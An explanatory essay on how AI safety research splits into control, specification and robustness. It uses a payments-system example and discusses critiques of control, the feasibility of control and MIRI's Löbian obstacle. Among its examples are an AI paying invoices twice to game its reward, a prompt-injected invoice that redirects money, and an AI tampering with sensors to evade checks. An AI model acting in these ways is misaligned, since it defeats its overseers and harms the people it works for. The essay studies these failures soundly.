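# How AI safety research is divided among control, specification and robustness

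## What control, specification and robustness mean, and what can be counted

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the technical work takes one of three approaches. Researchers can limit what a system can do (control), state what it should do and train it to do so (specification), or make it behave reliably under unusual and hostile conditions (robustness). A large part of this work is also called alignment, which Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe in *AI Alignment* as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values.

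Critics say that alignment researchers focus too much on control and on mathematical specification and proof. Some of these critics would prefer plans that aim for a good-enough outcome and still work when the forecasts behind them are wrong. Checking this complaint requires first defining "control", "specification" and "robustness", which researchers use in several senses, and then finding a way to count research.

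### One payments system, three approaches

Suppose a company lets an AI system handle its payments, about 10,000 a month. The system reads each invoice, compares it with the company's orders and sends the money.

Control limits what the system can do with the bank account. The company might require a person's approval for any transfer above a set sum, block the system from changing suppliers' bank details, and run a second program that screens each transfer before it leaves. These measures should work even if the system is trying to steal. The study of such safeguards is called AI control. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of the yearly survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes this research as assuming that the first very powerful AIs are misaligned and actively trying to get round safety measures, and asking whether people can still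 get useful work out of them while preventing sabotage.

Specification concerns what the company wants the system to do. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. This is easy for some tasks, such as picking out the tiles of an image that contain a traffic light. "Pay our bills properly" is harder to specify, because it leaves open whether the system should pay early to get a discount when cash is short, or pay an invoice that a manager disputes. A careless measure of success also does damage. If the company rewards the system for every invoice it closes, the system scores better by paying the same bill twice under two numbers than by catching the duplicate. Ji and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the system does well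 on the metric but badly by human standards.

Robustness is how reliably a system handles inputs nobody planned for, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar format, or one in which a fraudster has hidden text telling the system to send the money to a new account (a prompt injection). In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) measure reliability by the number of "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. A payments system that handles 10,000 invoices a month and is right 99.9% of the time has three nines and makes about ten bad payments a month. A fourth nine reduces that to one. This average is a poor guide to attacks, though, because a fraudster who finds one invoice that works will send it again. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that for most systems, the remaining risk becomes acceptable past some level of reliability. They think existential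 risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, are an exception, and that each further nine remains valuable there.

The approaches overlap more than the definitions suggest. For example, an approval threshold stops the fraudster's invoice if the sum is large. A rule to pay only accounts already on file stops it if the account is new, and training on forged invoices may teach the system to ignore the hidden line. An engineer could build all three together, and a paper about the result could reasonably go under any of the headings.

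### Words that carry several meanings

"Control" is the most confusing term because it can mean either the control problem or AI control. The control problem is how people can keep authority over AI systems more capable than themselves. It includes nearly everything in the field, even attempts to build a system that wants to accept correction and so needs few restraints. AI control is much narrower. It covers the approval thresholds and the screening program, but not what the system wants. Criticism that the field is obsessed with control may therefore be right if it refers to the control problem but wrong if it refers to AI control.

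Engineers use "control" in a third sense. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a physical or economic system by measuring and adjusting it, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The company's finance office could use it to time payments so that the cash balance stays near a target. The overview brief in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* credits control theory with helping engineers build aircraft and cars that they can test and guarantee will have an extremely low chance of failure, and notes that modern machine learning offers no such guarantees. A search for "control" will return work that uses any of the three meanings.

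"Specification" covers two nearly opposite methods. A formal specification is a requirement written in mathematics, for example that no transfer above $10,000 leaves the account without two recorded approvals. Formal verification then proves that a mathematical model of the payment software meets the requirement. Specification by training is for requirements that nobody has a comparable formula for, such as "pay only genuine invoices". People show the system examples, or compare its answers and mark the better one, and the system learns from their judgements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues for this approach because some intentions may have no crisp formalisation, so the specification may have to come from data. The approach depends on the paper's stated assumption that a system can learn what users intend with sufficiently high accuracy. Researchers using either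 method will say that they work on specification, though those who doubt this assumption have a reason to prefer proof, and those who doubt that anybody can write the formal requirement have a reason to prefer training.

Robustness can belong to a model or to a plan. If the payments system handles forged and garbled invoices well, the model is robust. But if the company dismisses all its accountants because it expects the next version to need no supervision, its plan is fragile however good the model is, because everything depends on one forecast. Keeping a few accountants who can take over costs money every year, but it is a robust strategy because the result is acceptable even if the forecast is badly wrong. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar argument about safety research. People save for retirement without knowing the details of the decades ahead, and researchers can likewise improve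 safety culture, build safety in early and prepare tools for a crisis without access to the powerful systems they worry about. Papers on adversarial robustness, the defence of models against hostile inputs, are not evidence of how much robust planning goes on.

### How earlier schemes divided the field

Ortega, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) made an early distinction between specification and robustness problems. They built small simulated worlds for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They scored each system by a reward function, which it could observe, and by a hidden performance function, which measured whether it behaved as intended. They classed a problem as one of specification if the two functions differed, and as one of robustness if they matched and the difficulty lay elsewhere. In the payments case, the reward is the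 points the company gives for closed invoices, and the performance function is its auditors' private tally of money well spent. If the two diverge, the company has a specification problem because it rewarded the wrong thing.

Some failures are hard to classify with this test. Ji and colleagues describe systems trained on a video game in which the coin lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the systems often ran to the end and ignored it. The reward had been correct, but the systems had learned the wrong goal. Ji and colleagues concede that this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, can be hard to tell from reward hacking in specific cases.

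In a 2018 post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance, with no category called control. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the post. CSET later used the same three categories and explained assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system.

Hendrycks and Mazeika split the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, summarised by Hendrycks (2023), uses the same four areas. Hendrycks and Mazeika relate them to a rough equation from risk analysis, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, in which the multiplication signs mean only that the terms interact. For example, robustness makes a payments system less vulnerable to a forged invoice, and monitoring reduces exposure by helping staff notice the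 forgery sooner. Alignment reduces hazards inside the model, such as dishonesty, while systemic safety addresses hazards in its surroundings, such as pressure on a finance office to skip checks.

Ji and colleagues chose four qualities that an aligned system should have: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Controllability means that people can direct the system and step in when they need to. In their table, it is a primary goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers. It is also a primary goal of all the methods they cover for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. A count based on this table would therefore include as "control" a great deal of work that most other schemes classify as alignment or specification.

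The more recent *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, has eight headings: alignment; security; robustness and reliability; interpretability and transparency; formal methods; evaluation and deployment; model governance; and socio-technical factors. "Specification" appears under both alignment and formal methods. "Control" appears only under robustness, in "safe reinforcement learning & control", while runtime monitoring and sandboxing are listed under evaluation and deployment. Its author calls the taxonomy a rough attempt with overlapping categories, probably biased towards familiar areas.

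Even a single scheme can change its categories from one year to the next. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international statement of research priorities, had a chapter on control that included research on societal resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb failures and misuse. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), gave societal resilience its own chapter, so the control chapter lost a topic even though no researcher had to change projects.

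### The sorting rule

All the counts that follow use one rule, which sorts research by topic.

| Class | Topic | What the topic covers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI control | Protocols meant to hold even if the model's aims are bad |
| Control | Monitoring | Watching a system's actions or written reasoning for signs of trouble |
| Control | Safeguards | Filters and other layers around a model that block harmful inputs or outputs |
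| Specification | Alignment training | Training that shapes behaviour towards what people want |
| Specification | Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check |
| Specification | Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of idealised reasoning agents |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand hostile inputs |
| Robustness | Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find its failures |
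| Reported separately | Interpretability | Studying what happens inside a model |
| Other | Everything else | Governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasting and so on |

Interpretability is a separate category because it can serve any of the three approaches. Examining the payments model's internals might provide input to an alarm, show what goal the training produced, or explain why the model accepted a forged invoice.

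The placement of safeguards is the most open to dispute. *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes them as hardened layers on top of an unsafe model that prevent harm even if the model has vulnerabilities. That description fits control, but the attacks the entry lists first, jailbreaks and prompt injections, come from outsiders, and defence against outsiders usually counts as robustness. The review lists safeguards and AI control as separate agendas. Conference papers on safeguards far outnumber those on AI control proper, so moving safeguards to robustness would make the control class much smaller.

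Other placements are debatable too. Ji and colleagues would count scalable oversight towards controllability. Agent foundations includes work on corrigibility, the property of not resisting shutdown or correction, which clearly belongs to the control problem. The 2025 taxonomy lists red-teaming under evaluation. The rule has no topic for formal verification, so papers on it fall under "other" unless they also fit agent foundations. Critics complain about proof, among other things, so a small specification class would not by itself refute them.

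### Papers, grants and staff

A paper count covers only work that researchers finished and that reviewers accepted at a chosen set of venues. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers ten major venues, treats peer-reviewed research as the place where definitions of safety are usually put into practice. That is fair for university work, but it leaves out blog posts, technical reports and companies' unpublished research. A count also gives a two-month experiment the same weight as a three-year project. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* figures cover only articles in English. Surveys that include more kinds of sources examine them in less depth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers Alignment Forum posts as well as papers, but its editors spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects.

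Grants show what funders chose to pay for, but the total depends on what is counted. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events, grants and publications up to mid-2026, separates individual grants, donors' yearly totals, venture investment, and pledges or budgets, because adding them together would count some dollars twice. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's main funder, gave about $177 million according to its individual grants and $305 million according to its yearly totals. A large grant may also have no research topic. Open Philanthropy's technical-safety spending jumped in 2017 mostly because of one payment for the general support of OpenAI. Grant totals also exclude the salaries that AI companies pay their own researchers, which probably helps explain why the dataset shows so little grant money for interpretability despite a steep rise in papers.

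Staff numbers come closest to measuring effort. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the working time of one full-time person, so two people working half time count as one FTE. FTEs are hard to count because companies seldom publish how their researchers divide their time, people change topics, and a list of safety organisations misses people such as a professor who spends a third of her time on adversarial attacks. A kind of work can also look larger or smaller depending on which of the three measures is used. Theorists need little beyond their salaries, while experiments on large models need expensive computing, so two teams of the same size can have very different budgets.

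None of these counts measures progress. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a count of company publications, calls its result an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to the thing of interest. RLHF is the clearest case. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025 through keyword searches, and attributes the rise to RLHF becoming standard practice for commercial models. Most of that growth may reflect the needs of products, and it would raise specification's share even if nobody got better at saying what a system should do. A topic's share can also fall while it gains researchers every year, if another topic grows faster. A decline doesn't mean that anyone solved the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation most associated with agent foundations, turned from technical research to communications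 and policy in 2024 with its central questions still open.

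## The criticism that alignment research is centred on control

Two books did much to make the control problem the central question of AI safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. He divided the answers into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell followed with *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). He proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their trying to do so is evidence that it has misjudged their preferences.

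Russell's proposal and most of motivation selection concern what a machine should aim at, so both belong to specification, even though the books call the problem one of control. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related terms. Some require that systems stay strictly under human control, while others require only that an AI produce good outcomes. In one, "AI control" means getting systems to try to do the right thing, which is nearly the opposite of what the term means now.

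A critic who calls alignment research "centred on control" could mean that researchers often describe their aim as keeping control, which is often true, or that they spend most of their time on control research. Counting papers, grants or staff can test only the second claim.

### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

The misuse objection is that alignment research, if it succeeds, could make AI more useful to people who want to do harm. For example, if the company's owner is laundering money, a payments system that does exactly what the owner wants will help launder more of it than a less reliable system would.

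The general argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will largely decide how the long-term future goes.
2. That future can go badly because AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them, or because people give bad aims to systems that obey.
3. Research on the control problem makes obedience more likely.
4. An obedient system carries out the values of whoever gives the orders and does nothing to improve them.

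This research therefore helps in futures that misaligned AI would otherwise shape, but does little for futures shaped by people who misuse obedient AI. It could even make those futures worse, since a dictator gains more from a reliable system than from an unreliable one. Perfectly obedient AI would have made a medieval kingdom more efficient without changing its king's values. The alternative is to aim at moral progress by encouraging the people who will direct powerful AI to reflect on their values and take the welfare of more beings into account.

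How much this criticism matters depends on how well things would go by default if AI obeyed. If p is the chance that advanced AI is obedient, a the average value of the futures in which it is, and m the average value of those in which it isn't, then the expected value of the future is p·a + (1 − p)·m. Control research raises p, and a small increase Δp adds Δp·(a − m). Moral progress raises a, which adds p·Δa. Suppose p is 80% and m is zero. If obedient futures average 50 points out of 100, one more percentage point of obedience adds 0.5 points, and one more point of moral quality adds 0.8. If they already average 90, the extra obedience adds 0.9 and does more good, assuming both improvements take equal effort. Someone should therefore worry more about disobedience than about the owners of AI if they expect those owners to be mostly decent, and less if they expect them to be mostly ruthless.

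The 80% figure comes from a forecast by the researcher Tobias Baumann, which Yampolskiy quotes. Baumann put the chance that AI would be aligned, in a narrow sense, with its operators' goals at about 90%, or about 80% after allowing for the views of other thoughtful people. He also warned that this would not mean that human values were in control of the future. His figure can't support a case for moving resources away from alignment, because his optimism rested partly on the expectation that people would put large resources into it once the problem became obvious.

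A common objection to this criticism is that control has to come first, because moral progress doesn't help people whom a misaligned AI has killed or disempowered. This is a good reason to continue control research but a weaker reason to postpone everything else, since whoever first commands a very powerful obedient system might use it to entrench their own values, and reflection would then come too late. Another objection is that obedient AI could itself help people think about ethics. It could, but only if its owners ask it to, and a company that earns money by automating office work has little reason to ask. The hardest objection to answer is that people disagree about what moral progress is. Advocates can recommend a fair process of reflection without deciding its result in advance, but they still need to persuade the powerful to take part, and nobody has a tested method for doing so.

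Counting papers helps only a little in assessing this criticism. The sorting rule places safeguards under control, and many safeguards exist to stop users from misusing a model, so a large control class would include work that addresses misuse. However, these safeguards restrict customers and outsiders, not the developer. Work on the values of developers and governments has no topic of its own and falls under "other".

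### Whether full control is possible

Yampolskiy objects to the goal of control itself, arguing that a superintelligence cannot be fully controlled. He complains that researchers have invested in the control problem without first showing that it can be solved. As an example, he uses a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
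| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it judges that exercise would do the passenger good |

Yampolskiy claims that none of the four kinds of control (explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated) can guarantee both safety and control. Against explicit control, he argues that a system ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or not. He says delegated control fails because the system decides everything. He applies this objection to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that the system would then follow the wishes of a hypothetical improved humanity, which might conclude that nobody should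 have children, and that real people would have lost control. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and he says they trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

The argument depends on three assumptions that a critic can reject. One is that control means having every order obeyed, even a self-contradictory one such as an order to disobey. A passenger who can always stop a self-driving car has all the control most people want, however the car responds to that order.

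Yampolskiy also studies only what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average and easier cases for later work. He reasons that a solution to the hardest case would probably handle the simpler ones. But a proof that the hardest case is impossible to control would not show that the systems companies run now are uncontrollable. He accepts that people can fully control a simple noughts-and-crosses program.

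The third assumption is that partial safety does not exist where humanity's survival is at stake, so only 100% safety will do. This is the easiest to reject, because cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% is a large gain even though 1% is still frightening. That is why Hendrycks and Mazeika value each further "nine" of reliability. Yampolskiy himself describes a compromise in which people give up some capability for some control, and says such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

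His case against delegated control has another weakness. He says an ideal adviser must have values different from ours, since one with the same values would not be very useful. But a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants can still be useful, because she knows more about medicine.

Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility results from other fields. For example, he takes the Good Regulator Theorem, which concerns devices that regulate a system, to mean that successful control requires a model of what is being controlled. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot control it. However, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, point out that the theorem applies to optimal regulators and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable with no model of the house. Their table of impossibility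 theorems also lists the uncontrollability of AI as proven only without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions". They conclude that such deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than that useful control is impossible.

The argument is still a serious challenge to anyone who promises certainty, including some advocates of mathematical proof. It doesn't settle whether the problem is solvable in practice. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's reply that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. He also quotes Paul Christiano's view that early failures on a problem are weak evidence that it has no solution.

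Counting papers does not help determine whether control is possible. But Yampolskiy also claims that most AI safety researchers are looking for a way to align a future superintelligence with the values of humanity. Other critics think this badly misdescribes the field's work.

### Task preferences and human values

Critics argue that most alignment work on leading systems teaches them to do tasks the way users like. A task preference is what somebody wants from a particular job, such as a poem that rhymes or code that runs. Human values are broader and include fairness and the welfare of others. Idealised values, which people would hold after long reflection, are broader still. A chatbot that refuses to help build a weapon has learned some limits, but nobody has trained it to work for a just society.

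Even researchers who sincerely want AI to serve humanity's values have practical reasons to work on narrower tasks. People can easily say which of two poems is better, but nobody can collect comparable data for "promote the flourishing of all sentient beings", because the results take decades to appear and the judges disagree. Customers also pay for finished tasks, such as processed invoices.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, describes how this happened at the leading companies. Around 2018, alignment researchers had several proposals for scalable oversight. The engineering that followed mostly applied RLHF, first to simple behaviours in toy environments and then to language models. This led to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The essay's author thinks someone who only wanted to make AI more capable would have done much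 the same. Some researchers also considered WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, an alignment project because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. According to the essay, ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT and borrowed ideas from InstructGPT.

How much difference RLHF made is in dispute. Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, has said that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if the company had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Against this, *What just happened?* cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which the essay says had been trained on examples. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) The finding is good evidence that human feedback made models more pleasant to use for their size, but it doesn't settle what would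 have happened to ChatGPT without it. The essay is also the account of one participant, who now regrets how little the field criticised the companies.

Reboot, a publication about technology, argues more generally that building products, though not wrong in itself, complicates a company's work on how to build aligned AI. It also questions whether the resulting methods are suited to preventing catastrophe. Companies do have an incentive to develop methods that help sell products, but such methods can still be useful for safety, since a model that misunderstood every instruction would also be dangerous.

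This criticism is about where research effort goes, so counting papers could test it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports steep growth in RLHF papers, which is what we would expect if the criticism were right. But the sorting rule uses the same topic, alignment training, for a paper that makes a chatbot more helpful and a paper that teaches it to weigh the interests of strangers. Until someone reads the papers and separates the two kinds, a large specification class shows that researchers are shaping behaviour, but not whose wishes that behaviour serves.

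### The opposite complaint

The critics discussed so far think the field is too attached to control, or has let commercial tasks displace larger aims. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that researchers have mostly abandoned the hard part of the control problem. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He uses "streetlighting" to mean working on problems because they are easy, even though they are not plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival.

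His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes human survival more likely. As this happens across the field, most researchers end up working on easy problems.

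Wentworth argues that something similar happens at the companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI meets two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, and the other holds a view that might, if interpreted generously, permit it. The executive adopts the second view as company policy.

He also offers a psychological explanation, using another imagined newcomer, Carol. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Neither feedback nor the usual cycle of trying something and fixing what breaks would then reveal the problem. She wonders whether one could do without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI will solve the rest.

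Wentworth blames recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thinks brings in fairly ordinary science and engineering students. He wants people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, working in a community mostly separate from the existing one. He cites ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as a model.

The case has a large gap, because Wentworth openly takes streetlighting as given and links to other essays for the arguments. He also concedes that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. His stories of Alice, Bob and Carol explain how a field could drift but give no evidence that this one has. Whether it has depends on questions such as whether debate would help with systems much more capable than people, which Wentworth doesn't argue in the essay.

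Readers who later reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* on the forum where it appeared disagreed about its value. One scored it −4 and argued that much of the alleged streetlighting was researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. This reviewer noted that the field, including agent foundations, was growing every year, and regarded most of the essay as a complaint that other researchers have different tastes. The reviewer also repeated researcher Leo Gao's reply that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer scored the essay +4 and praised its account of streetlighting, flinching and recruitment, but doubted that alignment research should aim so directly at one big problem. This reviewer thought that researchers with good taste can also make progress by following their curiosity.

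The history of AI supports Gao's reply. Critics dismissed neural networks for years as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding, and most AI papers were forgettable, yet the most capable systems now run on neural networks. Progress on a hard problem need not look like a direct attack on it. Wentworth's defenders can answer that he is worried about which work attracts money and newcomers, because a field can survive a lot of bad work but will struggle if bad work is what it rewards. That answer is fair, but it applies to theorists as well. Theorems are tangible results too, and a mathematician can spend years proving elegant ones about idealised agents without learning whether they apply to real systems.

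Wentworth's complaint is about where research effort goes, but topic counts can only partly test it. Both he and his critics would expect research with quick results to outgrow research on problems that nobody knows how to approach, though his critics think people are right to work where they can make progress. A small share for agent foundations would therefore fit either view. His claims about recruits are easier to test because they concern people's actual training. The reviewer who scored the essay −4 says he is wrong about the technical backgrounds of scholars at MATS, one of the field's main training programmes.

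## Formal specification and proof, from MIRI to guaranteed safe AI

Two research programmes have made mathematical proof central to AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wanted a theory of ideal reasoning agents before anyone built powerful ones. Guaranteed safe AI is a more recent proposal to prove that a particular system meets a written safety requirement. The two programmes try to prove different things and have different weaknesses, though critics of formal work often object to both at once.

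### Why MIRI wanted theory before systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the organisation turned to alignment around 2003 and made agent foundations its main work in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein set out the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It covered how an agent should model the world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematics and reason about agents more capable than itself, as well as designs that tolerate errors and ways to specify values.

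One of MIRI's (2015) two main reasons for starting with theory was that testing can miss what matters. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an automated search to design a circuit that produces a steady oscillating signal. The circuit it found used the tracks on the board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, and it contained no oscillator of the usual kind. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio. MIRI concluded that people who build a search process more intelligent than themselves need to test it and also understand why it will find only acceptable solutions.

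The other reason was that some problems would remain even with unlimited computing power. MIRI's example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Researchers know in principle how to get a high score out of a sealed box that gives points. The computer tries every program up to some length as a theory of the box, discards those that contradict what it has seen, and takes the actions that the remaining theories predict will score best, all without having to understand the theories. But the world doesn't give points for diamond, so the computer would have to look inside each theory, find the carbon atoms and count the right kind of bonds. It would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI said that nobody knew how to write such a program, however fast the computer.

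MIRI compared this to chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no calculating machine could play the game, because no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly if it had time to search every line of play. Another 46 years passed before a practical program, Deep Blue, beat the world champion. Deep Blue relied on the same ideas about searching through moves, though it didn't run Shannon's perfect method. Someone with only Poe's understanding of the problem was not ready to write a chess program, and MIRI thought AI researchers were in a similar position on alignment.

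The success of neural networks does not refute this argument, because MIRI already counted vision and conversation among the problems that researchers could solve in principle, provided that something scored the answers. The disagreement is over whether alignment is also such a problem. Researchers who train models on human feedback treat people's judgements as the score. MIRI replied that the correct behaviour of a very intelligent system will not always reduce to earning rewards from a much less intelligent supervisor. If MIRI is right, better training on human judgements eventually stops helping. But the case for doing theory first is much weaker if people can find ways to judge work they couldn't do themselves.

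### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI expected advanced AI to improve itself or build successors many times. Such a system needs a way to check that each new version will still pursue its goal. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor like itself, which can approve another, and so on.

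They began with agents that act only on proofs. Suppose the company's payments system worked this way. It would use a fixed set of axioms and rules, T, and make a transfer only after proving in T that the transfer was safe. The developer now offers a faster version, which uses the same T and follows the same rule. The current version can read the new code and prove this statement:

*The new version makes a transfer only if T proves that the transfer is safe.*

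To approve the upgrade, it needs a slightly different one:

*The new version makes a transfer only if the transfer is safe.*

The missing step is "if T proves that a transfer is safe, then it is safe". The current version already relies on T's proofs, but it has each proof available when it does so. It can't examine the new version's proofs in advance, because they will be about invoices that haven't arrived. If it could already work out everything the new version would do, it would have little reason to upgrade. It therefore has to trust whatever T might prove.

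The logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out for any consistent T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T proves φ itself. T can therefore prove this implication only for statements it can prove anyway.

In the proof, □φ means "T proves φ", and the starting assumption is that T proves □φ → φ. Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L equivalent to □L → φ.

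1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. T also proves □L, because it can check any proof that exists. So T proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 for itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 2, T proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves φ.

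Now let φ be "emptying the company's account is safe". If T could prove that any proof of φ in T would be correct, it could also prove φ, and the payments system could then empty the account. An agent that fully trusts its own proof system can therefore prove anything, which makes its proofs worthless, but without that trust it can't approve a successor that uses the same system.

A system that has all of T's axioms, plus the assumption that T's proofs are correct, can trust a successor that uses the weaker T. But each generation then has to be weaker than the last, and a system that starts five levels above T can hand over only five times before it reaches T. The *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical guide to the paper, explains that starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending chain still ends after finitely many steps. The lost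 strength also matters in practice, because the stronger system can prove theorems that T can't.

The *Walkthrough* describes several repairs that fail. One defines a transfer as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This is meant to ensure that any chain of proofs ends in a safe transfer. But under this definition, a proof that a transfer is acceptable makes it acceptable, which is the assumption Löb's theorem needs. T can then prove that every transfer, including theft, is acceptable.

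Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways round the obstacle. In one, an agent using system T₀ trusts a successor using T₁, which trusts one using T₂, and so on without end. A condition on each step prevents the systems from proving their own reliability. All the systems are at least as strong as T, but in the version based on ordinary arithmetic, the condition makes the agent believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. In the other method, the agent can trust its successors for an unknown number k of handovers. People outside the system can see that k may be as large as they like, but it isn't clear what the agent would mean by believing in k. The *Walkthrough* presents both methods as technical victories rather than designs for a real agent.

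How much the obstacle matters depends on whether an agent needs proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected value. Today's language models don't decide what to do by proving theorems, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from helping to build their successors.

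Defenders of proof can reply that ordinary confidence isn't enough for a system that changes itself very often. If each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the system's goal, and the errors are independent and permanent, the goal has about a 63% chance of being corrupted after a billion changes. This is a good argument for a system that will make a billion unsupervised changes, but a weaker one for companies that release a few models a year, test each one and can return to an earlier version.

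### The reviews of MIRI's research

In 2016, Open Philanthropy evaluated the quality of this research. MIRI sent five papers and results that it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the written work, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One programme officer spent about 100 hours studying the agenda and its relevance to safety.

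Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund, though it called the second judgement especially tentative. According to its summary of the advisers' discussion, the work was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One exception was a paper on getting proof software to reason about its own proofs, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written.

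The sample was not ideal. Four of the five items were about uncertainty in mathematics, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work. They were unimpressed, but we can learn little from this, since reviewers would also be unimpressed by mediocre work.

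The advisers' view of the research's relevance has held up better. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning is still the dominant method, so anyone who expects it to produce transformative AI by 2036 has reason to take this view seriously.

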